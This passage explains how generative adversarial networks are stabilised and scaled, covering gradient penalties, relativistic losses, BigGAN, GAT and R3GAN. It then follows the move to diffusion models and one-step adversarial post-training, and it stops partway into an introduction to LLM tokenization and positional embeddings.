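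On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation reached an FID of 29.3, better than the 40.2 for the WGAN gradient penalty and 42.6 for weight clipping. An older method that pushes all of a layer's stretch factors towards 1 did about as well, at 29.0, and did better on a second dataset. Spectral normalisation also kept working at high learning rates, where the WGAN penalty failed. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, a GAN without normalisation collapsed at the beginning of training, while the spectrally normalised one kept improving. However, BigGAN, a much larger model, still collapsed with spectral normalisation.

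### The R1 and R2 penalties

When the generator already matches the data, its images should stay where they are, which requires a flat discriminator. The WGAN penalty asks for a steepness of 1 even then, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN either. They proposed two penalties that aim for zero:

R1 = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real images

R2 = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over generated images

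(R1 is unrelated to the language model DeepSeek-R1.) On the Dirac-GAN, both reduce to the penalty on ψ that produced the inward spiral. In experiments on all ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training soon led to mode collapse without a penalty but remained stable with R1. The StyleGAN models later adopted R1.

### The relativistic loss

Gradient penalties do little to stop a generator from leaving out part of the data. An ordinary discriminator judges each image separately. If one boundary can separate the real images from the generated ones, the generator can therefore lower its loss by moving all its images just across the nearest part of that boundary.

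In *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed comparing images in pairs. If C is the discriminator's logit, x_r a real image and x_g a generated one, the output is

D(x_r, x_g) = sigmoid( C(x_r) − C(x_g) )

where sigmoid is the function that turns a logit into a probability. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains it as the probability that the real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. The discriminator minimises −log D(x_r, x_g), and the generator minimises the same expression with the two images swapped.

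Suppose a real image scores 4 and a generated one scores 3. An ordinary discriminator gives the generated image a 0.95 probability of being real, so the non-saturating loss has a slope of only 0.05 with respect to its score. The relativistic loss depends on the difference between the two scores, which is 1, and its slope is 0.73, so the generator still has a strong gradient for closing the gap. Because every real image is used as a comparison, the loss in effect places a decision boundary near each one.

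### What the proofs cover

Only the circling near the equilibrium has a remedy that is proven to make training converge. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with an R1 or R2 penalty converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. Huang and colleagues extended the result to the relativistic loss and showed that training with this loss doesn't always converge without a penalty.

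Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters and has a gradient almost everywhere. This result addresses the vanishing signal, but the proof does not cover training with that distance. Spectral normalisation provably bounds the discriminator's slope, but the evidence that this stabilises training is experimental.

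Mode collapse is only partly understood in theory. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes. With the relativistic loss, a downhill path to the right answer therefore exists, but gradient descent may not find it. Researchers have only experimental evidence about early training, when both networks are far from the equilibrium.

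### Rival losses under equal tuning

Papers that propose a new loss often tune it more carefully than its rivals. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (*Are GANs Created Equal?*, 2017) compared seven GAN losses using essentially the same network design. On each dataset, they tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and other options for each loss. They then retrained each loss's best version 50 times from different starting weights. The table gives the average FID for four of the losses.

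| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The gradient penalty was the best of the seven losses on faces and the worst on digits. A supposedly worse loss could beat a better one if it received enough extra tuning. Lucic and colleagues concluded that much of the reported progress may have come from more computation, and they found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating one.

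In their own averages, WGAN with clipping had a lower FID than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, by a negligible margin on digits but by almost 14 points on faces. However, it was more sensitive to settings carried over from another dataset. The study also used only one fairly small network and didn't include spectral normalisation, R1 or the relativistic loss. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, a follow-up by Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), still described GAN training as dependent on heavy tuning and many tricks.

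### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2 in a model they named R3GAN. They first tested these components on StackedMNIST with a small network. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help the relativistic version. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, which R1 doesn't cover. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations under the ordinary loss and all of them under the relativistic loss. R1 alone works in StyleGAN2, so whether it is enough seems to depend on the network.

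They then removed StyleGAN2's special features one after another, including the mapping network, the noise inputs and a device that shows the discriminator how varied a batch is. The networks stayed about the same size and trained on the same number of images throughout. The FID on 256 × 256 faces changed as follows:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
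| The same with the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network as well | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

After the original network was stripped down, most of the improvement came from the new network design. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made this redesign possible. R3GAN still has requirements, including careful starting weights and no batch normalisation.

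After full training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with a published 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The gap was smaller in the more controlled comparison, at 7.05 against 7.52. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's recall of 0.59 was higher than that of earlier GANs but slightly below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues hadn't yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale generation from text.

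## Do GANs improve predictably with scale?

In January 2019, Goodfellow posted five generated faces on Twitter with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" (reproduced in Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) reprinted the series in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* and identified the models as the original 2014 GAN, DCGAN, CoGAN, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Brundage and colleagues (2018) had already used such a series in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as an example of fast progress, ten months before StyleGAN came out. They pointed out that generated images had gone from crude to nearly photographic within a few years (reprinted in Paste's *10 Harrowing Examples from a New Report*).

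The improvement was real, but the series covers only one subject, shows one picture per model, and doesn't measure how varied each model's images are. The face dataset used to train Progressive GAN held only 30,000 images, all much alike. A generator that produces convincing portraits may still fail to produce convincing crowd scenes.

The series also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of new methods, because both changed. Network designs went from DCGAN's convolutions to StyleGAN's mapping network, while images grew from 64 × 64 pixels to 1024 × 1024, or 256 times as many pixels. Some of this growth depended on the new methods, since attempts to enlarge convolutional GANs had failed before DCGAN. Measuring the effect of size alone requires a controlled experiment.

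### BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) ran the first systematic test of GAN scaling in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They started from SA-GAN, which held the record on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, and increased the batch size and then the network size.

| Version | Batch size | Parameters (millions) | FID | Inception Score | Updates before collapse |
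|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN | 256 | 81.5 | 18.65 | 52.5 | no collapse in 1,000,000 |
| Larger batch | 2,048 | 81.5 | 12.39 | 76.9 | 732,000 |
| Layers 50 per cent wider | 2,048 | 173.5 | 9.54 | 93.0 | 295,000 |
| Three further changes (BigGAN) | 2,048 | 158.3 | 8.51 | 99.3 | 165,000 |

Increasing the batch size eightfold raised the Inception Score by 46 per cent, and widening the layers raised it by a further 21 per cent. Brock and colleagues suspect that a large batch covers more of the variety in the data and so gives both networks better gradients. A large batch also requires more computation per update. When the second model in the table collapsed, it had processed nearly six times as many images as SA-GAN.

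Some of the 46 per cent gain may not come from the larger batch size. The gain is measured against SA-GAN, which held the earlier published record, and Brock and colleagues also halved the learning rates and updated the discriminator twice for each generator update. Among their own runs, increasing the batch size fourfold, from 512 to 2,048, raised the score by 31 per cent.

Their best-known result, a fall in FID from 18.65 to 7.4 and a rise in Inception Score to 166.5, comes from a later version, BigGAN-deep, and a sampling method called truncation. Truncation redraws any number in the latent code that exceeds a threshold, which makes the images more typical and less varied. Brock and colleagues chose the threshold at which the Inception Score matched that of real validation images. Without truncation, BigGAN-deep had a lower FID, 5.7, but an Inception Score of only 124.5.

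BigGAN-deep is also a poor example of the effect of size. It has four times as many layers as BigGAN but only 85 million parameters, about half as many, because its layers are designed to use fewer parameters. Doubling the depth of the original design had not helped.

Larger models were also less stable. Image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates, so Brock and colleagues reported scores from copies of the model saved just before the collapse. The largest stretch factors of some generator layers grew sharply when the collapse happened. But limiting those factors didn't prevent it, which suggests that the growth was a symptom of the collapse, not its cause.

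An R1 gradient penalty on the discriminator kept training from collapsing but lowered the Inception Score. The score fell by 45 per cent at the recommended penalty strength of 10, and by 20 per cent at a strength of 1, the lowest that still prevented a sudden collapse. Dropout and other constraints on the discriminator involved a similar trade-off. The best results came from letting training collapse and using a copy of the model saved beforehand.

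The discriminator memorised much of its training data. It classified over 98 per cent of the training images correctly but only 50 to 55 per cent of the held-out ones, about the same as guessing.

### BigGAN with more data

Brock and colleagues then trained on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a labelled photograph collection about two hundred times the size of ImageNet. They kept the batch size at 2,048 and tried three network widths, generating images at 256 × 256 pixels.

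| Version | Parameters (millions) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Width 64, without BigGAN's design changes | 317.1 | 48.38 |
| Width 64 | 99.4 | 23.48 |
| Width 96 | 207.9 | 18.84 |
| Width 128 | 355.7 | 13.75 |

(These FIDs use a classifier trained on JFT-300M, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet figures. Real validation images scored 1.94.)

On JFT-300M, the number of parameters rose 3.6-fold from the narrowest to the widest full BigGAN, and FID fell by 41 per cent. The second increase in width helped more than the first, so there was no sign of a limit at these sizes. On ImageNet, the widest setting brought no benefit. Training on JFT-300M also stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates without heavy penalties. A larger dataset is harder to memorise, which may explain both differences from ImageNet, but Brock and colleagues didn't test this directly.

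The design changes mattered at least as much as width. At width 64, they halved FID while removing two thirds of the parameters, mostly from separate class tables for each layer. Three widths are also too few to establish a formula, and Brock and colleagues didn't propose one.

### Transformers at four sizes

Later large GANs provide little evidence on whether GANs improve predictably with scale. StyleGAN-XL, from 2022, has 166 million parameters and an FID of 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. GigaGAN, from 2023, has 569 million parameters and a worse FID of 3.45. The two differ in design, training and use of pretrained networks, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller GANs are better. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) regard such large GANs as single, heavily tuned models rather than evidence that a recipe scales.

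Their own model, GAT, uses the same recipe at four sizes. The generator and discriminator are both transformers, in which each position draws information from the others through attention. A separate, pretrained autoencoder compresses each 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers than the image. The generator produces such a grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into an image. The loss approximates R3GAN's.

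| Model | Layers | Width | Generator / discriminator parameters (millions) | Learning rate | FID after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 12 | 384 | 29 / 39 | 0.0004 | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 12 | 768 | 117 / 105 | 0.0002 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 409 / 323 | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 28 | 1,152 | 602 / 468 | 0.000133 | 4.02 |

An epoch is one pass over the dataset. Final FID fell with each increase in model size, and the larger models mostly had lower FID throughout training.

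Enlarging the networks alone had not worked. One problem was that the generator's early layers did almost nothing. When Hyun and colleagues removed one of these layers and generated the same images again, the images barely changed, and different latent codes produced nearly identical values in the early layers. The ordinary loss depends only on the final image, so the last few layers can produce it largely by themselves, and the extra depth adds little.

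To fix this, they had the generator output an image at four depths. They added noise to these outputs, most to the earliest and none to the last, and the discriminator compared them with real images with the same amounts of noise. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so the early layers only have to get the overall layout right, and later layers refine it. This lowered FID throughout training. An older method that shrinks the intermediate images instead of adding noise did worse than no intermediate supervision at all.

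The other problem was that large models diverged at learning rates that suited small ones. A single layer shows why. Suppose its output is w · x, where x is a list of C numbers of typical size 1, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w by −η × g × x. On the same input, the output then changes by

−η × g × ‖x‖² ≈ −η × g × C

A layer twice as wide therefore changes its output about twice as much per step. Hyun and colleagues compensated by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width:

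learning rate = 0.0004 × (384 / width)

This argument assumes plain gradient descent, whereas they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. The stronger support comes from an experiment in which they swapped the learning rates of the two smallest models. GAT-B diverged, and its FID rose from 15.6 to 56.7. GAT-S learned too slowly and went from 22.1 to 26.4. (These FIDs come from 5,000 images, not the 50,000 behind the table.)

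They also enlarged the generator and the discriminator separately. Both changes lowered FID, but enlarging the discriminator lowered it considerably more. Their explanation is that the quality of the discriminator's feedback limits how good the generator can get.

### The power law

Hyun and colleagues took one FID from each model and fitted a power law:

FID ≈ 3.52 × 10^5 × C^(−0.456)

where C is the total training compute in billions of FLOP. It includes both networks, the decoder and the gradient penalties. Doubling the compute multiplies FID by 2^(−0.456), or about 0.73, a cut of 27 per cent. Halving FID takes about 4.6 times the compute.

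GAT-XL's FID fell from 4.02 after 20 epochs to 2.96 after 40, so doubling its training multiplied FID by 0.74. The fit includes the 40-epoch result but not the 20-epoch result, which still agrees well with it.

The effect of size is less regular. The steps from GAT-S to GAT-B and from GAT-B to GAT-L each roughly tripled the total parameters, but FID fell by 37 per cent in the first step and 52 per cent in the second. The second step also doubled the number of layers, so depth may have helped more than width.

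A stricter test is to predict the largest model's FID from those of the smaller ones. With parameters multiplied by training images as a rough substitute for compute, a power law fitted to the three smaller models predicts an FID of about 2.8 for GAT-XL after 40 epochs, 6 per cent below the actual 2.96. That is encouraging, but Hyun and colleagues fitted their curve after all four models had finished training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a much larger one.

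The fit has only four points. Three come from 20-epoch runs and the fourth, GAT-XL's, comes from a 40-epoch run, so the fit mixes the effects of model size and longer training. According to the formula, the runs cover only about a 36-fold range of compute, which is narrow compared with the ranges in studies of language models.

Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) found, across several hundred diffusion-type models, that retraining with different random numbers typically moved FID by about 1.3 per cent. GANs may vary more. Four 10-epoch runs of GAT-S had FIDs between 28.9 and 31.2, calculated from 5,000 images. But even a 5 per cent error in FID at one end of the range of scales would change the exponent by only about 0.014.

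The formula's lack of a minimum FID matters more, because it lets the predicted FID fall towards zero, although even two finite sets of real images score above zero. The autoencoder also limits image quality. Switching to a newer one lowered GAT-L's FID after 20 epochs from 4.60 to 3.73.

If the minimum FID is 1, a curve through the same smallest and largest models needs an exponent of about −0.55 for the part of FID above 1. At ten times GAT-XL's 40-epoch compute, this curve predicts an FID of 1.55, while the formula without a minimum predicts 1.04. Four points are too few to show which curve is more accurate. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) included a minimum when it fitted FID against compute for four diffusion models, and estimated it from the FID of real data.

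GAT's training also uses DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large image collection, and C doesn't include the compute for that earlier training. An extra term rewards GAT's discriminator for matching DINOv2's features. After 20 epochs, this lowered GAT-S's FID from 39.0 to 22.1 (on 5,000 images), a larger improvement than the one from scaling GAT-S up to GAT-B.

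The benefit of size doesn't seem to depend on pretrained features. After 10 epochs without them, GAT-B's FID was 31 per cent below GAT-S's, compared with 23 per cent with them. But this comparison covers only the two smallest models, so the scaling exponent without them is unknown.

All four points also come from ImageNet with class labels. Hyun and colleagues trained GAT on faces and on captioned photographs too, with competitive results, but at only one size each. The GAT results are good evidence that this recipe improves steadily over the range tested, but weak evidence for any particular exponent beyond that range.

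### One step against many

After 60 epochs, GAT-XL reached an FID of 2.18, which Hyun and colleagues call the best result for a one-step generator on this benchmark. The power law predicts about 2.46 from the 40-epoch result. However, they increased the gradient penalty a hundredfold for the last 20 epochs, so the better score isn't a test of the power law.

Their comparison includes these models:

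| Model | Kind | Network passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| MeanFlow-XL | related to diffusion | 1 | 3.43 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1 | 3.45 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| DiT-XL | diffusion | 500 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL | related to diffusion | 500 | 2.06 |
| SiT-XL with pretrained features | related to diffusion | 500 | 1.42 |
| LightningDiT-XL | related to diffusion | 500 | 1.35 |

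GAT-XL's lead over StyleGAN-XL is small, and StyleGAN-XL has less than a third of the parameters. But StyleGAN-XL's FID may be partly due to its ImageNet-trained discriminator. When FID is computed with CLIP features instead of the usual ones, GAT-XL leads by more, at 1.86 to 2.62. GAT-XL also covers more of the variety in the real images, with a recall of 0.572 against 0.530.

The many-step model most comparable to GAT-XL is the SiT-XL that also used pretrained features, and its FID is much lower, at 1.42. GAT-XL's main advantage is speed. It generated an image in 0.08 seconds, while DiT-XL took about 15 seconds on the same chip.

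## Why did diffusion models overtake GANs, and where is adversarial training used now?

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. For each training example, the software takes a real image, draws random noise of the same size, and blends the two:

noisy image = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the noisy image and t, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over all pixels. If a pixel has the value 0.6, its noise is −1 and t is 0.25, the network receives 0.2. A prediction of −0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it over many steps.

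The model needs these steps because training with squared error teaches it to predict averages. Suppose a very noisy pixel is equally likely to have come from a clean value of −1 or 1. The best guess under squared error is 0, even if no real image has that value. Guesses like this make a one-step image blurry. Removing only a little noise at a time lets the model settle on one of the possible images.

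### The turning point in 2021

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported FIDs on ImageNet of 2.97 at 128 × 128 pixels, 4.59 at 256 × 256 (compared with 6.95 for BigGAN) and 7.72 at 512 × 512. The diffusion model matched BigGAN-deep with as few as 25 passes per image and covered more of the variety in the data. Adding a second diffusion model that enlarges small images lowered the FID at 512 × 512 to 3.85.

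Diffusion models overtook GANs with a better network and a technique called classifier guidance. At each denoising step, guidance also moves the image in the direction that raises a classifier's score for the desired class. This makes the images more typical and less varied, much as truncation does in BigGAN.

Guidance raised a doubt about the comparison. The image follows a classifier's gradient, rather as a generator follows its discriminator's, and FID also relies on a classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) asked whether guided diffusion models scored well because they were beginning to resemble GANs. It replaced the classifier with a diffusion model that can predict the noise with or without the class label, and exaggerated the difference between its two predictions:

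guided prediction = prediction without label + s × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

where s is greater than 1. This also gave very realistic images, so diffusion models don't need a classifier's gradient to produce them. The drawback is that each step now takes two passes through the network.

### A better loss or an abandoned rival?

One explanation for the shift to diffusion is that the training target for each noisy image is fixed, whereas a GAN generator's target moves whenever the discriminator changes. A diffusion model therefore can't circle an equilibrium as a GAN's two networks can, and researchers can track its progress by measuring the training loss on held-out images. Dhariwal and Nichol gave a similar reason for choosing diffusion, in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*. They wrote that GANs often collapse without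 carefully chosen settings, which makes them hard to scale and to apply to new kinds of data.

The diffusion loss also helps with coverage. Every training image contributes to it, so the loss rises if the model fits a rare kind of image poorly. A GAN generator's non-saturating loss is averaged only over generated images, so it doesn't directly penalise leaving out a kind of image. This is consistent with the higher recall that researchers have measured for diffusion models.

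Branwen, an independent writer who has trained large GANs himself, argues that researchers dropped GANs without a fair test. When he wrote his essay, around 2022, he knew of one modest scaling law for a diffusion model and none for GANs. The evidence of instability came mostly from old designs and small datasets. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on the 292 million images of JFT-300M without a collapse, though others cite their paper as proof that GANs are unstable. Branwen thinks it unlikely that GANs would be unstable with a million images, stable with hundreds of millions, and hopelessly unstable again with billions.

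His other evidence comes from Tensorfork, an informal group he belonged to. In 2020, the group trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, without using labels, on about 110 million images, a mixture of ImageNet, faces, anime drawings and general photographs. It called these "chaos runs", because the usual view was that each dataset needed its own model and that training on the mixture would be unstable. Both models trained stably. StyleGAN2 produced little more than suggestive blobs, while BigGAN improved steadily but was still far from converging. BigGAN also had a bug in the starting values of its normalisation layers, which the group found only after it had disbanded.

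Branwen asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none. Brock told him he had stopped working on BigGAN because his interests had changed. Branwen concludes that GANs lost out largely through historical accident and fashion. He also considers GANs' bias towards quality over coverage an advantage for most applications.

The JFT-300M runs are better evidence than the chaos runs, for which Branwen gives no scores. On ImageNet, BigGAN collapsed only after it had learned to make good images and its discriminator had memorised much of the data, so a model still far from fitting its data may not have reached the point where it would collapse. Branwen's search for failures is also weak evidence, because researchers seldom publish failed runs.

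Newer results support Branwen's claim that GANs can scale. R3GAN trained stably with a simple loss in 2025, and GAT's FID fell steadily as the model grew in 2026. But GAT also supports the case for diffusion. It scaled only after Hyun and colleagues changed its training, and a comparable diffusion-type model still had a lower FID.

The two explanations are compatible. Researchers could probably have made GANs scale much earlier, but diffusion gave them good images with less trouble. Training GANs and diffusion models on the same very large dataset, with equal compute and tuning, would settle how much the loss itself mattered, but neither R3GAN nor GAT does this.

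### Why GANs didn't take over text

GANs never had a comparable period of success with text. The main obstacle, which Goodfellow had pointed out, is that words can't change by small amounts. Suppose a generator gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, and draws "cat". Raising the probability of "cat" to 0.61 would usually leave the drawn word unchanged, so the discriminator's score wouldn't change either. Backpropagation therefore has no gradient to pass back through the draw.

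Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) got round this in *SeqGAN* with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its choices. The discriminator scores a finished sentence, and that score is the reward. The generator's update follows

average of reward × gradient of log p(token | text so far)

This formula uses the gradient of the token's probability, which the generator can compute, so it needs no gradient from the discriminator. To score a token in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN has the generator finish the sentence several times and averages the discriminator's scores. The resulting signal is noisy, whereas likelihood training gives the model a correct answer for every token. The generator also needs likelihood training first so that its sentences are good enough to learn from.

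*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) showed that models trained on likelihood alone wrote better text than GANs at the same level of variety. Earlier comparisons, in which GANs seemed to write better sentences, had neglected variety. Any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become about 0.69 and 0.31. The paper therefore compared both kinds of model across a whole range of temperatures. Learned judges did return in LLM training, but in a stage that follows likelihood training.

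### Adversarial training as a finishing stage

Developers of image, video and sound models now often combine the two methods. They train a diffusion model with the squared-error loss, then fine-tune it against a discriminator so that it can generate a sample in one or a few steps. A discriminator suits this task because it can learn to recognise the blurry averages that squared error produces.

Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) did this for music and sound effects in *Stable Audio 3*. After diffusion training, they spent 10,000 steps training a copy of the model to predict the original's final output directly. They then dropped the original and trained the copy with a relativistic loss against real recordings with the same text prompts. The discriminator also had to tell correct prompts from shuffled ones, so that it couldn't ignore the text. The table gives results for their largest model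 when generating two minutes of music. FAD is the audio counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

| Version | Steps | FAD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion training only | 50 | 0.116 | 3.90 |
| With both later stages | 8 | 0.101 | 0.81 |
| With both later stages | 1 | 0.273 | 0.28 |

With eight steps, the fine-tuned model was faster and better than the original, but with a single step it was much worse. At each of the eight steps, the model guesses the whole recording. Before the next guess, the software adds back fresh noise, less each time, so later steps can correct earlier mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial stage, because the 10,000-step training stage before it also changed the model.

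Lin and colleagues introduced Adversarial Post-Training (APT) in 2025 to turn a text-to-video diffusion model into a one-step generator. A later version generates one compressed frame per pass, fast enough for live streaming. *One-Forcing* (Feng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) investigated why generating video in one step is so hard. In the model studied, 92.5 per cent of the bending in the path from noise to video happened in the noisiest tenth of that path, where generation starts. A one-step model has to make its whole prediction from there, with no later step to correct it.

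One-Forcing also generates video frame by frame. It combines a GAN loss on real videos with distribution matching, which trains the model so that the distribution of its outputs resembles that of a larger diffusion model. Distribution matching alone had left one-step videos blurry. One-Forcing scored 83.76 on VBench, a benchmark of video quality and agreement with the prompt. This was the highest score among the one-step generators in the paper's comparison that produce video frame by frame or block by block.

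### ROAD and the critic as bottleneck

Most one-step methods for text-to-image models use the GAN loss only as a supplement, because training with it alone had been unstable and produced images that followed their prompts poorly. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) asked whether adversarial training itself or the critic, their term for the discriminator, caused these problems. They started a one-step generator from the weights of SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, and trained it on 500,000 captioned images with the ordinary non-saturating GAN loss, making no further use of the original SDXL.

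Li and colleagues' critic passes each image through DINOv3, a pretrained vision network with frozen weights. A fixed random transformation mixes the resulting features, and small trainable networks called heads then score different parts of the image. They took this layout from earlier GANs and changed three things.

The earlier heads were convolutional, and making them larger raised FID. Ordinary transformer heads caused a collapse, but transformer heads worked once spectral normalisation and other limits kept their output from changing too sharply. Letting the heads attend to individual words in the prompt also improved the match between text and image.

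The random mixing was meant to stop the critic from relying on a few features, but over a long run the critic adapted to that one mixing. Training improved quickly and then deteriorated. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing in a saved critic with a new random one, the gap between its scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. They therefore drew a new mixing every 5,000 steps and left everything else unchanged. Standard remedies for an overfitted critic barely helped.

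Their last change was to the R1 penalty. With many scores per image, the usual practice is to average them and penalise the slope of the average. If two scores have slopes of 3 and −3 with respect to a pixel, the average slope is 0 and the penalty disappears, although both scores are sensitive to that pixel. ROAD instead penalises the average of the squared slopes, which is 9 here. Computing every slope separately would be slow, so the software gives each score a random sign, adds them up and takes one gradient of the sum. This gives the right penalty when averaged over the random signs.

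| Critic for one-step SDXL | FID |
|---|---|
| Convolutional heads | 19.02 |
| Larger convolutional heads | 21.52 |
| Ordinary transformer heads | collapse |
| Transformer heads with limits on their slope | 14.54 |
| The same, with new mixing every 5,000 steps | 12.08 |
| With the new penalty as well (ROAD) | 11.03 |

Changes to the critic thus cut FID by 42 per cent from the convolutional version, which is good evidence that the critic had been limiting this method. The original SDXL scored 19.29, and the best rival one-step method scored 15.23. ROAD also matched the best FID of DMD2, which combines distribution matching with a GAN loss, in about 11 per cent of the GPU-hours. On a second model, SD3.5-M, ROAD's one-step FID was 13.73, compared with 18.01 for the original with 40 passes.

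These FIDs overstate ROAD's lead because Li and colleagues checked FID every 500 steps and kept the version with the lowest value, but tested the rivals as released. On SD3.5-M, ROAD scored below the original model on all three measures designed to predict human preferences. Enlarging the critic's frozen network didn't reliably lower FID. The medium-sized DINOv3 gave 12.08, while the smaller one gave 15.14 and the larger one 16.33. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the generator and the critic, which ROAD improves but doesn't fully fix.

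### One-step generators without a discriminator

In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) remove the discriminator altogether. They first train a network to restore images that are 80 per cent noise. They then feed it pure noise and compare batches of its images with real ones in the feature spaces of frozen networks. An algorithm finds a transport plan that moves one batch onto the other over a short total distance, and the generator learns to reduce that distance. A Wasserstein GAN has a similar aim, but it trains a critic to estimate the distance, whereas this algorithm computes the transport plan directly for each small batch. A second loss term pushes the generated images apart to preserve variety.

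Their larger model, with 405 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.19 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 2.18 for GAT-XL. Training took about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. W-Flow, an earlier one-step method that also matches distributions directly, used about 16 times as much compute to reach 1.33.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, lowered the FID to 1.155 by also training the network's internal features to match DINOv2's while it restored noisy images. When they applied a similar loss to images generated from pure noise, recall fell from 0.45 to about 0.25 or less in all 17 versions they tried, so a model trained without a discriminator can still lose variety.

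Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used the Fréchet distance itself as a training loss. Estimating FID reliably takes tens of thousands of images, too many to backpropagate through at once. They therefore kept running statistics over a large number of recent images and computed gradients only for the current batch. This turned a many-step model into a one-step generator, lowering the FID of its one-step images from around 300 to 0.72.

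Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68. A lower FID doesn't mean that generated images are better than photographs, since people can still easily tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues propose dividing a model's Fréchet distance by that of the real validation images and averaging the result over several feature networks, so that real images score 1. Park and colleagues' best model has an FID of 1.19 but scores 7.10 on a version of this measure that uses five networks.

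ROAD and the methods without a discriminator all evaluate images using frozen, pretrained networks, but only ROAD also trains part of its discriminator along with the generator. It is still unclear whether this extra training is worth the added instability, because ROAD's main results are for generating images from captions, while the others' are mostly for generating them from ImageNet classes.

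## How does a large language model learn to predict text?

Likelihood training needs a network that gives a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all LLMs use a transformer for this, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their model translated sentences, using an encoder to process the original and a decoder to produce the translation. LLMs keep only the decoder. Olmo 3, a family of LLMs from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), still follows this basic design (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

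### From text to vectors

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat". A program called the tokenizer first splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words therefore end up as one token, while rare words take several. The first transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Ai2's Bolmo models work on bytes instead.

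A look-up table then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. An embedding has 512 numbers in the first transformer and 5,120 in the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. The numbers in the table are parameters too, so training sets them.

The embedding of "cat" is the same wherever the word stands, so the network also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of waves to the embeddings:

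number 2i at position pos: sin( pos / 10000^(2i/d) )

number 2i + 1 at position pos: cos( pos / 10000^(2i/d) )

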